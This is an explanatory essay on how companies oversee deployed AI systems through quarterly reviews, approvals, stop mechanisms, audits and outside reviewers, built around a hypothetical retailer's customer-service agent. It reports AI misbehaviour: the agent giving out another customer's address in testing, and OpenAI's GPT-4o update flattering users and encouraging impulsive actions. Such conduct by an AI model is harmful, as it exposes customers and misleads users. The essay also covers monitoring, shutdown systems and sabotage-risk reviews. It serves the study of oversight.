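On May 14, Dana Reyes tells the retailer's leaders that the customer-service agent gave a tester another customer's address in 2 of 40 attempts. Her report can help customers only if the leaders hear it, understand it, and act on it by providing money or people or giving an order. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, leaders will act on only about half of the problems that owners bring them (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

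### Where a warning gets lost

Leaders may not hear about a problem because someone played it down in reports to them, or because it came up late in a long meeting, after key people had left. They also won't hear about a system that nobody has listed, and incomplete lists seem to be common. In February 2026, the consultancy Protiviti surveyed 345 executives, board members and IT leaders. According to BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use*, nearly half of large organizations couldn't fully see which AI tools their employees were using. Another 2026 survey, by Larridin, found that only 38% of companies had a complete inventory of their AI applications, although 92% of top executives expressed full confidence in AI's impact. Larridin sells software for measuring AI use, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but both surveys suggest that many companies don't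 know about all the AI they use.

Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because a leader who has misread a number may seem just as confident as one who has read it correctly. IHI's *AI Monitoring*, a blog post from a nonprofit that works on healthcare quality, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would soon return to the hospital. Its main score, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was above the usual threshold. The oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and learned that most of those flags were wrong.

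Both results can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will return to the hospital, and the model flags 70 of them along with 270 of the other 900. It flags 70% of the patients who return and 30% of those who don't, so it can tell them apart to some degree. But only 70 of its 340 flags (21%) are right, and nurses who keep getting false alerts will soon ignore every alert.

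Reyes's finding of 2 addresses in 40 attempts suggests that somebody who wants another customer's address can probably get one. At 5% per attempt, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding, if the attempts are independent. Leaders could underestimate this risk because two addresses may sound trivial. A worried leader might instead overestimate the harm by applying the 5% to the quarter's 400,000 conversations and concluding that the agent had leaked 20,000 addresses. That estimate would be wrong because the tester was trying to make the agent fail and most customers aren't.

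Even leaders who understand a problem may approve a solution without providing the resources for it. In the update, Reyes asks for the agent's old and new versions to be tested on 2,750 cases by May 29. Grading both sets of answers by hand takes about 183 hours, which is more than two people can do by then. If the chief executive approves the test but nobody supplies the graders, the leaders haven't really acted.

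An order may also fail to reach the people who must carry it out. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, every director said the senior team's decisions became clear priorities, but only 78% of top executives agreed. Only 54% of the executives said leaders two levels below them could clearly explain the company's main priorities. A quarterly review avoids part of this problem because the owner is in the room when leaders decide.

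### Five minutes for each system

Suppose the retailer has 24 systems and its leaders set aside two hours for the review. Each system gets five minutes, including questions. If the leaders first spend 12 minutes on earlier action items, that drops to four and a half minutes, and reading the update aloud takes two of them.

Equal time is a poor way to divide the meeting because many systems will have little to discuss. If Reyes's agent takes 20 minutes, the other 23 systems still get about 4.3 minutes each. The table shows other ways to use the two hours, each with 12 minutes for old actions.

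| Method | The other 108 minutes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By risk | 12 minutes each for the 6 riskiest systems, 2 minutes each for the other 18 | A system that somebody wrongly rated as low-risk gets little attention |
| By exception | 18 minutes each for 6 systems that exceeded a limit, had a serious incident, lack a result or gained new powers | Leaders don't discuss a problem that none of the rules picks out |
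| One deep examination | 39 minutes on one system, 3 minutes each for the other 23 | At four meetings a year, covering all 24 systems takes six years |
| Silent reading first | 30 minutes to read all 24 pages, 78 minutes for questions | Some leaders will skim |

IHI recommends matching the intensity of monitoring to the risk, which is a sensible default for meetings too. Reserving discussion for exceptions gives the worst problems more time, but every owner should still submit a page. Examining one system in depth lets leaders read some of the failed conversations and ask the tester how the test worked. They will probably understand the other 23 pages better afterwards.

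Silent reading takes 18 minutes less than having owners read everything aloud, assuming pages of about 300 words and leaders who read 240 words a minute. There is little evidence that it improves understanding. The nearest example comes from *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), a study based on interviews with 17 people working with AI or data science. One described a board that used to have developers present their reports, but switched to reviewing them without a meeting because presentations had become burdensome and hard to schedule. This suggests that reading is more convenient, but it doesn't show whether the board learned more or less than before.

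The retailer could combine the methods. If it spent 30 minutes reading, 12 on old actions and 30 on one system in depth, it would have 48 minutes left, or eight minutes for each of the six systems with the most serious problems.

### Hospital managers who asked about problems

The US federal studies examined whether managers used data more. Hospital studies come closer to testing leaders' attention. In one, a randomized field study reported in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) selected 92 US hospitals at random, then randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month program that began in January 2005. Senior managers visited a work area, such as an emergency department, to watch people work and hear their safety concerns. They then met with the area's manager and some of its staff to decide what to do. After about three months, they moved on to another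 area.

Before and after the program, nurses rated how much they agreed that quality and safety were improving, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 program work areas analyzed and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas at the control hospitals. After adjusting for differences such as hospital size, Tucker and Singer found that the program had lowered ratings by 0.17 points, a small but statistically significant effect. The average area in the program had identified 19 problems and acted on 11.

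Ratings improved more in areas where senior managers took responsibility for resolving a larger share of the problems. The study estimated that taking on an extra quarter of the problems was associated with a rating about 0.2 points higher. Ratings also improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy. Tucker and Singer conclude that the managers' presence helped only when it led to active problem solving. This is plausible, but the overall share of problems that an area acted on made no significant difference by itself.

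Two examples from the study make its conclusion more persuasive. In one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in together. Managers and staff moved the work to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In one emergency department, the manager spent a 30-minute meeting getting staff to rank their problems. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. These were among the largest changes in the study, and chance probably accounts for part of them, since the average for one area could depend on a handful of nurses.

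The hospitals were chosen at random, but the managers decided which problems to take on, so the successful areas may simply have had better managers. The study also can't show whether patients became safer, because the hospitals wouldn't share their incident data. Nurses may have given lower ratings partly because the program had made them think about what was wrong. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that attention from senior leaders is enough by itself.

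An AI company should be careful about copying the preference for easy problems. Tucker and Singer suspect that hospital problems are fairly similar in importance, which would let small fixes add up. The retailer's problems vary more, since an address leak matters far more than a clumsy greeting. Leaders could approve each easy fix in a sentence and spend their time on the leak.

### More favorable results

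*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports a smaller randomized trial in 23 units of one hospital. Executives were to visit 11 of the units three times, about four weeks apart, to ask staff about safety. Afterwards, nurses in those units rated their unit's attitude to safety 78.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 77.9 in the other units, which is no real difference.

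Nurses in the visited units who had taken part in a session scored 81.0, compared with 74.9 for nurses in the other units who hadn't. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the visits improve the attitudes of those who take part. But attendance was voluntary, and nurses who already thought well of the hospital may have been more likely to come. The hospital had addressed 8 of the 12 main themes before the second survey, so a complete lack of action can't explain the weak overall result.

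*Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) reports a larger improvement at a Saudi hospital. The share of favorable answers about safety culture rose from 69.4% in 2023 to 78.5% in 2025, after leaders made 27 visits. However, the hospital also went through accreditation and ran another safety program in those two years, and the study had no proper comparison group.

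Most of this research measures what staff think. Foster and Mazur's *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (2023) reviewed 12 studies, only one of which looked at clinical outcomes. In that study, urinary infections from catheters fell after the visits began. Hospitals that stop the visits can also be missing from the evidence. Tucker and Singer mention an earlier program at seven hospitals. Two kept it going for three years and reported better staff views of safety, but the results for the other five went unreported.

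### Hospital boards that discuss quality

Studies of hospital boards seem more encouraging. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 19 studies, including one of 490 US hospitals. In that study, hospitals whose boards had a specific agenda item on quality averaged 6.5 on a risk-adjusted measure of deaths, compared with 8.6 for the rest. The review also covers *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010), which surveyed more than 700 board chairs and found that boards at high-performing hospitals were more likely to review a summary of quality figures regularly.

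A gap in deaths like this could appear even if the boards' discussions did nothing. Suppose 100 well-funded hospitals have a death rate of 5%, and 100 poorly funded ones have a rate of 9%. Boards discuss quality at 80 of the well-funded hospitals and 40 of the poorly funded ones:

- average where boards discuss quality: (80 × 5% + 40 × 9%)/120 ≈ 6.3%
- average where they don't: (20 × 5% + 60 × 9%)/80 = 8.0%

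The difference comes entirely from funding. Researchers can adjust for funding if they have the figures, but it is harder to adjust for something like an unusually good chief executive. Only one study that Parand and colleagues reviewed reported controlling properly for such differences.

The 490-hospital study also found no significant link between deaths and whether the board heard about corrective actions after patients came to harm. This could mean that such reports achieve little, or that hospitals with more problems have more corrective actions to report.

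The link may also depend on the country. Jha's later survey of 132 English board chairs generally found a weaker association between board engagement and quality than in the US. Chairs in both countries tended to greatly overestimate their own hospitals' performance. Many of these boards receive quality figures regularly, so leaders can hear the numbers and still have the wrong impression.

*Implementation of hospital governing boards* has the most direct evidence on quarterly meetings. It reports that hospitals whose boards reviewed performance at least quarterly met more management standards, but quarterly review was not among the practices linked to better patient experience. A board that follows official guidance may hold regular reviews and meet other standards without the reviews improving anything for patients.

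*What is the relationship between hospital management practices and quality of care* (Ward, Phiri and colleagues, 2024) covers management more broadly. Of the 111 associations it collected, 55 were significantly positive, 55 were not significant and one was negative. Chance alone would produce only about three positive results, so better-managed hospitals probably tend to provide better care. But 22 of the 25 studies compared hospitals at a single point in time and only one was a randomized trial, so they are weak evidence that adopting any particular practice would improve a hospital.

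### What is known about AI reviews

There is much less research on AI reviews. Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people in mid-2023, eight of whom worked at organizations with a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Only one of these boards met quarterly, and it was among the three with no power to make decisions.

Six participants named leadership support as an ingredient of success, and three considered it the most important one. They said real commitment from executives often brought staff, funding and attention. Ten named integration with existing governance, which is an argument for adding a quarterly AI review to a meeting leaders already hold. Thirteen saw tension with profits as a challenge, so a fix that delays a product may test a leader's support. The interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners believe, but they don't show that boards with more support prevented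 more harm.

Recent surveys suggest that people at different levels of a company see its AI differently. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on another Pearl Meyer survey, of 116 directors, executives and senior managers. The executives most likely to be implementing AI were the least convinced that anyone clearly owned the decisions and results. In Protiviti's survey, 45% of IT leaders considered AI a significant cyber risk, compared with 30% of executives, according to BriefGlance. This gap may mean that executives are missing something or that IT leaders are too worried.

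These surveys measure opinions, not what executives know about their systems. A company could test its leaders a week after the review by asking each one what the most serious open problem is and what they decided to do about it. If seven leaders give five different answers, the organizer should change the next meeting.

### When leaders hear and do nothing

Leaders who ask about problems and then ignore them can lead staff to stop reporting them. Singer told Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that asking without acting creates "a negative spiral around safety culture". A safety officer in Tucker and Singer's study described staff becoming more aware of problems, then resentful when they saw no solutions. Neither account measures whether people reported less afterwards, but that would be understandable. If the retailer's tester reports the address leak in May, August and November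 and never gets a reply, the tester may not report it in February, and leaders might mistake the silence for an improvement.

A reply takes very little effort, even when the answer is no. A tester who is told "We won't fix this before August because the new model will replace this part of the agent" at least knows that somebody read the finding, and can object if the reason is wrong.

Written updates also make it harder for leaders to claim they didn't know. If the notes from May 14 include the tester's finding and the agent leaks an address in July, a regulator or journalist can ask what the leaders did in between. This matters even more for directors, who have legal duties to oversee the company. Expecting that question may push leaders to act, but it may also lead them to keep vaguer notes or ask owners to report bad news by phone.

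A participant in Hadley and colleagues' study complained that audit paperwork is useless when a company hides it behind legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. Hiding review notes this way could make it harder for a company's own staff to follow up. Recording what the leaders decided and why, including when they accept a risk for a limited time, is better protection.

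### Getting a decision and checking it

An update that ends with "we are monitoring the situation" gives leaders nothing to decide. Reyes could instead offer them a choice: "Lend us enough graders to finish by May 29, or keep the refund limit at $50 until the August review." Leaders can then compare the drawbacks of each option. Owners who don't need anything can write "no decision needed", so that leaders don't invent work for them.

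A senior leader should be responsible for any action that needs money or help from another department. Reyes can't order the security team to restrict the agent's access to customer records, but the head of security can.

Leaders should also ask whether an action would prevent the problem. Almohanna and Alharbi's hospital graded its follow-up actions, rating changes to the system higher than measures that depended mainly on staff's memory or training. Of 51 actions, it rated 12 strong, 32 intermediate and 7 weak. By the same logic, removing the agent's access to other customers' addresses would be a strong action, while adding "never reveal addresses" to its instructions would be a weak one, because the agent may not follow them.

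If the meeting starts with old actions, a long discussion of new problems can't push them off the agenda. Each action should be marked done, late or dropped, and "done" should require some evidence. The Saudi hospital checked supporting documents or sent someone to look. For the address leak, the rule of three requires about 60 attempts without a leak to show that the leak rate has fallen below 5%, so repeating the tester's 40 attempts would not be enough.

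Old actions can also pile up faster than people can complete them. If a company finds 19 problems a quarter and deals with 11, the averages for a work area in Tucker and Singer's study, it will have 32 unresolved problems after a year. Discussing each for one minute would take 32 minutes of a two-hour meeting. Leaders should therefore drop the less important problems openly and give the reason, or assign more people to the fixes.

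A finance company in Hadley and colleagues' study judges its review process partly by the number of overdue findings. People can lower this number by moving deadlines, so the list of actions should show each action's original due date next to its current one.

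## Why a review is not an approval

Cancelling the retailer's quarterly review on May 14 would not stop Dana Reyes's agent from answering customers that afternoon with its new model and $200 refund limit. But if the retailer had cancelled an April meeting at which leaders had to decide whether to raise that limit, it would have stayed at $50 until they met.

A meeting is an approval, like a release gate, if the system can't go ahead without a decision from it. If the system carries on when the meeting is cancelled, the meeting is a review, whatever it is called. For example, a "launch approval board" is holding reviews if teams launch on schedule whenever it can't find a date to meet.

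### The same evidence, opposite outcomes

This quarter, the agent failed 16 of its 500 test cases, which doesn't settle whether its true failure rate is above or below the retailer's 3% limit. If the agent were waiting for launch, this result would delay it, because Reyes would have to show that the rate was under 3%. But the agent is already running, and it stays on after the quarterly review because the head of legal, if he wanted to switch it off, would have to show that the rate was over 3%.

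With 500 cases, any number of failures from 8 to 22 leaves 3% inside the 95% interval, and the outcome then depends on who has to prove what. Even the agent's 8 failures at launch were in that range.

OpenAI has sometimes put the burden of proof on itself. Its Frontier Governance Framework reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's September proposal to require safety documentation before a training run continues follows the same principle, although the company still regards full safety cases as a goal.

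At a review, someone who doubts the system usually has less information and less time than its owner. Reyes, the owner, has the logs, the test cases and a month to prepare, while the head of legal has a one-page update and a few minutes.

The doubter also has to argue against a system that people already depend on. Before launch, the retailer would only forgo future savings by refusing the agent. By May, the agent is handling 4,400 conversations a day. At five minutes each, that is about 367 hours of work, so replacing it would take more than 50 people working seven-hour days. Leaders are right to consider this, but it means they may keep the agent running despite evidence that would have stopped its launch.

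Nobody has to sign anything at a review. The notes might read "leaders discussed the address leak", and if the agent gives out an address in July, everyone who attended can truthfully say they never approved it. A salesperson may also tell a wholesale customer that senior leadership reviews the agent every quarter, which is true but sounds like an endorsement. The notes should therefore state that leaders do not approve anything by hearing an update. If the leaders decide to leave a known fault in place, one named leader should accept the risk.

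### Who says yes at AI developers

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff appointed by the company's leadership reads reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. But the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

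OpenAI specifies that leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A launch could go ahead if the group never met, but not without a decision from the chief executive or the designee. By the cancelled-meeting test, then, the group reviews and the chief executive approves. This arrangement at least makes one person answerable, but that person has strong commercial reasons to say yes, so it matters who checks their decisions.

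In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes what changes at each step:

| Step | What the model gains | Checks before the step |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Access to the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of staff's past coding sessions |
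| From staff use to release | Many more users and tasks, including people who want the model to cause harm | More evaluations, automated attacks on the most advanced models, outside testing of the most capable ones, and a second look at alerts from staff use |

The last of these checks sensibly links monitoring to approval, because whoever decides on the release can see how the model behaved on real work.

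At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and signs off each Risk Report with the chief executive. Anthropic also requires explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to risks that other companies' models already create. The extra approval makes sense because every developer can make this argument at the same time, and then they all go ahead.

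A Risk Report is both a recurring report and an approval. If the two executives sign late, that can delay new plans that depend on the report, but the procedure does not shut down models already in use. For those models, the process works much more like a review.

Under Google's framework, a leadership team either approves a model or asks for more. The second option is useful because approvers who can only say yes or no may say yes to avoid conflict.

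Rules for staff use of new AI models have tended to be looser than rules for public release. Under a goal that it retired in October, Anthropic could let staff use a new model temporarily before its alignment audit was complete, but planned to finish the audit before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company answered that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another answered that all its external tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack skills had taken place before such deployment. These answers are from July 2025, before the incidents that led OpenAI to tighten its rules.

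Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, has proposed that a technical team and a separate board share oversight of internal deployment. The separation is appealing because the people who understand a new research model best are often the most eager to use it. But the board would depend on the technical team for nearly everything it knew.

### A warning that did not stop a launch

A company can require approval before a launch, hear a warning during that process, and launch anyway. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

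OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, though none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy.

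OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

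The update was supposed to be released only if there was a good case for it, but in practice the testers had to prove that something was wrong, and they had only a feeling to set against favorable numbers. OpenAI responded by making behavior problems such as deception and unreliability grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative or user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, introduce an optional early trial for some updates, and announce even subtle changes.

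The decision probably looked better at the time than it does in hindsight. Testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens. If one flagged update in ten were bad, blocking every flagged update would hold back nine good ones for each bad one. A better response to a vague warning is to delay the launch for a few days and find out what is bothering the testers. In this case, someone could have given the model a series of bad ideas and counted how often it praised them.

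A quarterly review would have been far too slow to catch the update, but it could have improved the launch gate beforehand. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. If the owner had written "sycophancy" on the "not tested" line of a one-page review update in January, a leader could have asked for a test before the next launch.

### What approvals do badly

Approvals take time, and some of the changes they delay are improvements. If a company makes 120 important changes to its systems in a quarter and each waits three working days for approval, the delays total 360 working days. Long holds are a bigger problem for AI developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that keeping frontier training paused will lengthen release cycles for autonomous agents.

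Delay can also prolong harm. If OpenAI's Sunday-night fix had needed the full launch process, people would have used the sycophantic model for longer. A company should therefore let staff make some changes immediately and get approval afterwards. These would usually include returning to an approved version or removing one of the system's powers. A new instruction intended to make the system safer might need approval first, since it could have side effects.

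Approvers can also start approving changes without properly checking them. Spending twenty minutes on each of 120 changes would take every committee member a full working week, so members will start to skim. A long run of approvals is a warning sign. If about one request in ten deserves a refusal, the chance that 60 in a row are all sound is about 0.2%, so a committee that has approved 60 in a row has almost certainly approved some bad ones. Nobody knows the true share of bad requests, but the company can test the committee by submitting a request with an obvious fault and seeing whether anyone objects.

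The most serious limitation of approval is that approvers have to judge a system before they know how people will use it. After its long-running model misbehaved in staff use, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. A stricter approval process might not have helped, because nobody knew which tests to add. The retailer had no test cases for wholesale customers when they gained access to the agent on May 1. By the August review, the retailer will have more than three months of their conversations.

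So leaders at a review know more than approvers did at launch, but their meeting has less effect on whether the system runs. A company can give the review more power in several ways, each with a drawback.

### Approvals that expire

Suppose the retailer's approval of the agent expires on August 31 unless a named leader renews it at the August 13 review. If the retailer cancels that meeting, it has two and a half weeks to hold another or it must turn the agent off. Reyes also has to make the case for her agent again.

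An approval can also end when its assumptions stop being true. For each model it accepts under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes down why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The retailer could have written in March that its approval assumed version 13 of the agent, a $50 refund limit and no wholesale customers. By May 1 all three assumptions would have been false, and Reyes would have needed a new approval well before the review.

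The date should be definite. Anthropic's rule for temporary internal use allowed "a reasonable period of time" for the audit. A limit of thirty days would have been easier to enforce because it would have been clear when the time had run out.

OpenAI's research systems use a permission that lasts for seconds. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds by withdrawing the model's permission to run. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because computers store the result of each permission check for a short time. If the central system fails, the models also stop, because a missing response is treated as a refusal. This suits research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and money, but a hospital would not want its patient-monitoring software to stop because a server in another building had crashed.

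The main drawback of expiring approvals is that good systems will lose approval because of paperwork. If each of the retailer's 24 owners has a 95% chance of having their evidence ready on time, all 24 will be ready in only about 29% of quarters. In most quarters, then, at least one system faces a shutdown because a test result is missing. Leaders will be tempted to grant automatic extensions, and after a year of these the approvals will no longer expire in practice.

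The retailer can reduce this pressure by making the consequences of a lapsed approval milder. The agent could drop to a $25 refund limit and lose access to customer records, but still answer questions about opening hours. The retailer should also limit quarterly expiry to its six riskiest systems, while the other 18 approvals could last a year. All six owners would then be ready in about 74% of quarters, and leaders would have time to read the evidence.

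### Limits that suspend a system

Leaders can also agree in advance that a certain result will suspend a system without further discussion. The head of legal then doesn't have to win an argument in the meeting, and the rule also applies between meetings.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Suppose the retailer suspends the agent whenever more than 3% of its 500 test cases fail, which means 16 failures or more. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.5% would still be suspended in about 19% of quarters by chance, while an agent with a true rate of 4% would avoid suspension about 15% of the time.

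The retailer could wait for 23 failures, which would be clear evidence of a rate above 3%. It would then suspend the 2.5% agent in fewer than 1% of quarters, but catch the 4% agent only about 28% of the time. More test cases would reduce both errors. If the retailer can't run a larger test every time, it could set two thresholds: 16 failures would trigger a larger test and a lower refund limit, and 23 would trigger suspension.

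Automatic limits also give owners a reason to avoid bad results. At an ordinary review, Reyes can report 3.2% and ask for help. If her agent would be switched off at that rate, she may choose easier cases or argue that some of the failures don't count. Karnofsky worried about similar evasion under Anthropic's old policy. Someone other than Reyes should therefore choose and grade the cases that can trigger a suspension, which means paying for a second tester.

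### A named person who can stop it

No set of limits will cover every fault, so someone also needs the authority to stop a system on judgment alone. At the retailer, the engineer on duty can already cut off the agent's access to customer records in a serious incident. The retailer could extend this power to cases where the engineer, like the sycophancy testers, only suspects a serious fault.

The authority to stop a model is useful only if the stop works. OpenAI learned this in September, when an automatic shutdown failed. Its newer system stops models through the shared infrastructure that runs them. According to 日本時事新聞, this means it doesn't matter whether a researcher remembered to build a stop function into a particular program.

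Round-the-clock cover is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small retailer could instead lower the agent's refund limit and remove its access to customer records at night, when nobody is on duty.

People will also hesitate to stop the agent if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm. The chief executive should promise in advance not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and should keep that promise even if the first unnecessary stop comes on the busiest Saturday in December.

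Restarting the agent should require approval from someone other than the person who stopped it. If the engineer on duty stops it on a Saturday, it stays off until Reyes shows that it is safe and the head of security agrees to turn it back on.

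## Why a review is not independent oversight

On May 14, Dana Reyes reports that the retailer's agent failed 16 of 500 test cases. Her team wrote the cases, ran them and graded the answers. The leaders can't check any of this in five minutes, and most of them want the agent to succeed, since replacing it would take more than 50 people.

Independent oversight needs a checker who doesn't answer to the people being checked, can see the raw evidence, and can get findings acted on. At a quarterly review, these advantages are split between different people. The tester has seen the raw evidence but works for Reyes, while the chief executive can order almost anything but has read one page. Errors can go unnoticed even if everyone is honest. For example, Reyes may grade a doubtful refund as correct because she understands why the agent made it, and nobody else in the room has read the conversation.

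A company can ask internal auditors, directors or outsiders to check an AI system. The further they are from the system's owner, the freer they are to criticize it, but they usually know less about it.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts their possible work at an AI developer into three levels, which would also suit the retailer:

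| Level | A question the retailer's auditors could ask | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do Reyes's test cases predict how the agent treats real customers? | Quickly |
| System | Can the engineer on duty really cut off access to customer records? | More slowly |
| Governance | Did anyone with authority approve the $200 refund limit? | Slowest |

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous behavior, but they cost the most and are the most likely to delay a release. According to the paper, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay valid longer. The retailer could sensibly start with a governance audit, because an auditor could probably find out in a day who approved the refund limit.

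A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or have its own chief auditor bring in specialists. One advantage of the mixed arrangement, according to the paper, is that the company can limit who sees its most sensitive information. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk, but people outside the company have more reason to doubt their independence. If the chief executive sets the auditors' budget and pay, reporting to the board won't do much to protect that independence.

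Few AI developers promised much of this in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with a reason given for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

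The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median score and this best-practice score was the largest of the four areas in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analyzing AI risk don't exist yet. That seems right, since a company can appoint an auditor without new scientific research.

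The scores measure written promises. A company could have a good audit team but leave it out of its framework, or describe a team that does very little. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has announced a rewrite, so the scores may not apply to the current documents.

### What directors have to know

Many large US companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks.

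The leading recent case is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015, three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to its products, and a shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the facts he alleged suggested the board had no system for monitoring food safety. It had no committee for the subject, no process that required managers to report on it, and no regular schedule for discussing it, such as every quarter or twice a year.

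Blue Bell's managers had received alarming reports about food safety, but the board's minutes contained no evidence that managers had shared these with the directors, who did hear some favorable information. The company pointed out that it had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court didn't accept these as a substitute for the board's own effort to monitor safety.

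In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors. Two of the company's 737 MAX airplanes had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On the facts alleged, several things were missing at Boeing:

- a board committee with direct responsibility for airplane safety
- regular board discussion of safety
- a process that required managers to report on safety, as opposed to occasional reports that passed on mainly favorable or strategic information
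- a way for employees' safety complaints to reach the board

At this early stage, the judges had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, so the facts were never tested at trial. The legal standard is also low, because directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith. A board with a mediocre reporting system would probably meet it.

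A quarterly review by senior leaders doesn't meet even this standard by itself, because it is a meeting of managers, and Blue Bell's managers knew about the reports. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, however, the Court of Chancery held that a company's officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs to their superiors or the board. A head of security who hears about a serious data leak at a review may therefore have a legal reason to pass it on.

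These rulings matter more to an AI developer than to the retailer. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. Model safety is similarly central to a company that sells little besides AI models, but a customer-service agent may not be a central risk for the coat retailer.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Directors get most of their information from the company's own managers, but an outside reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it. METR, the research group that compared developers' safety policies, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

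A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of the August report's section on models acting on unintended goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

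The reasoning matters because models become more capable with almost every release. If the risk is low only because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. A leader who heard only that outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

The review also shows the value of seeing evidence that the public can't. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

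METR's review was a limited form of oversight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and couldn't order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement might never have come up internally, since Anthropic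 sets the threshold, measures its own models against it, and faces the consequences if they cross it.

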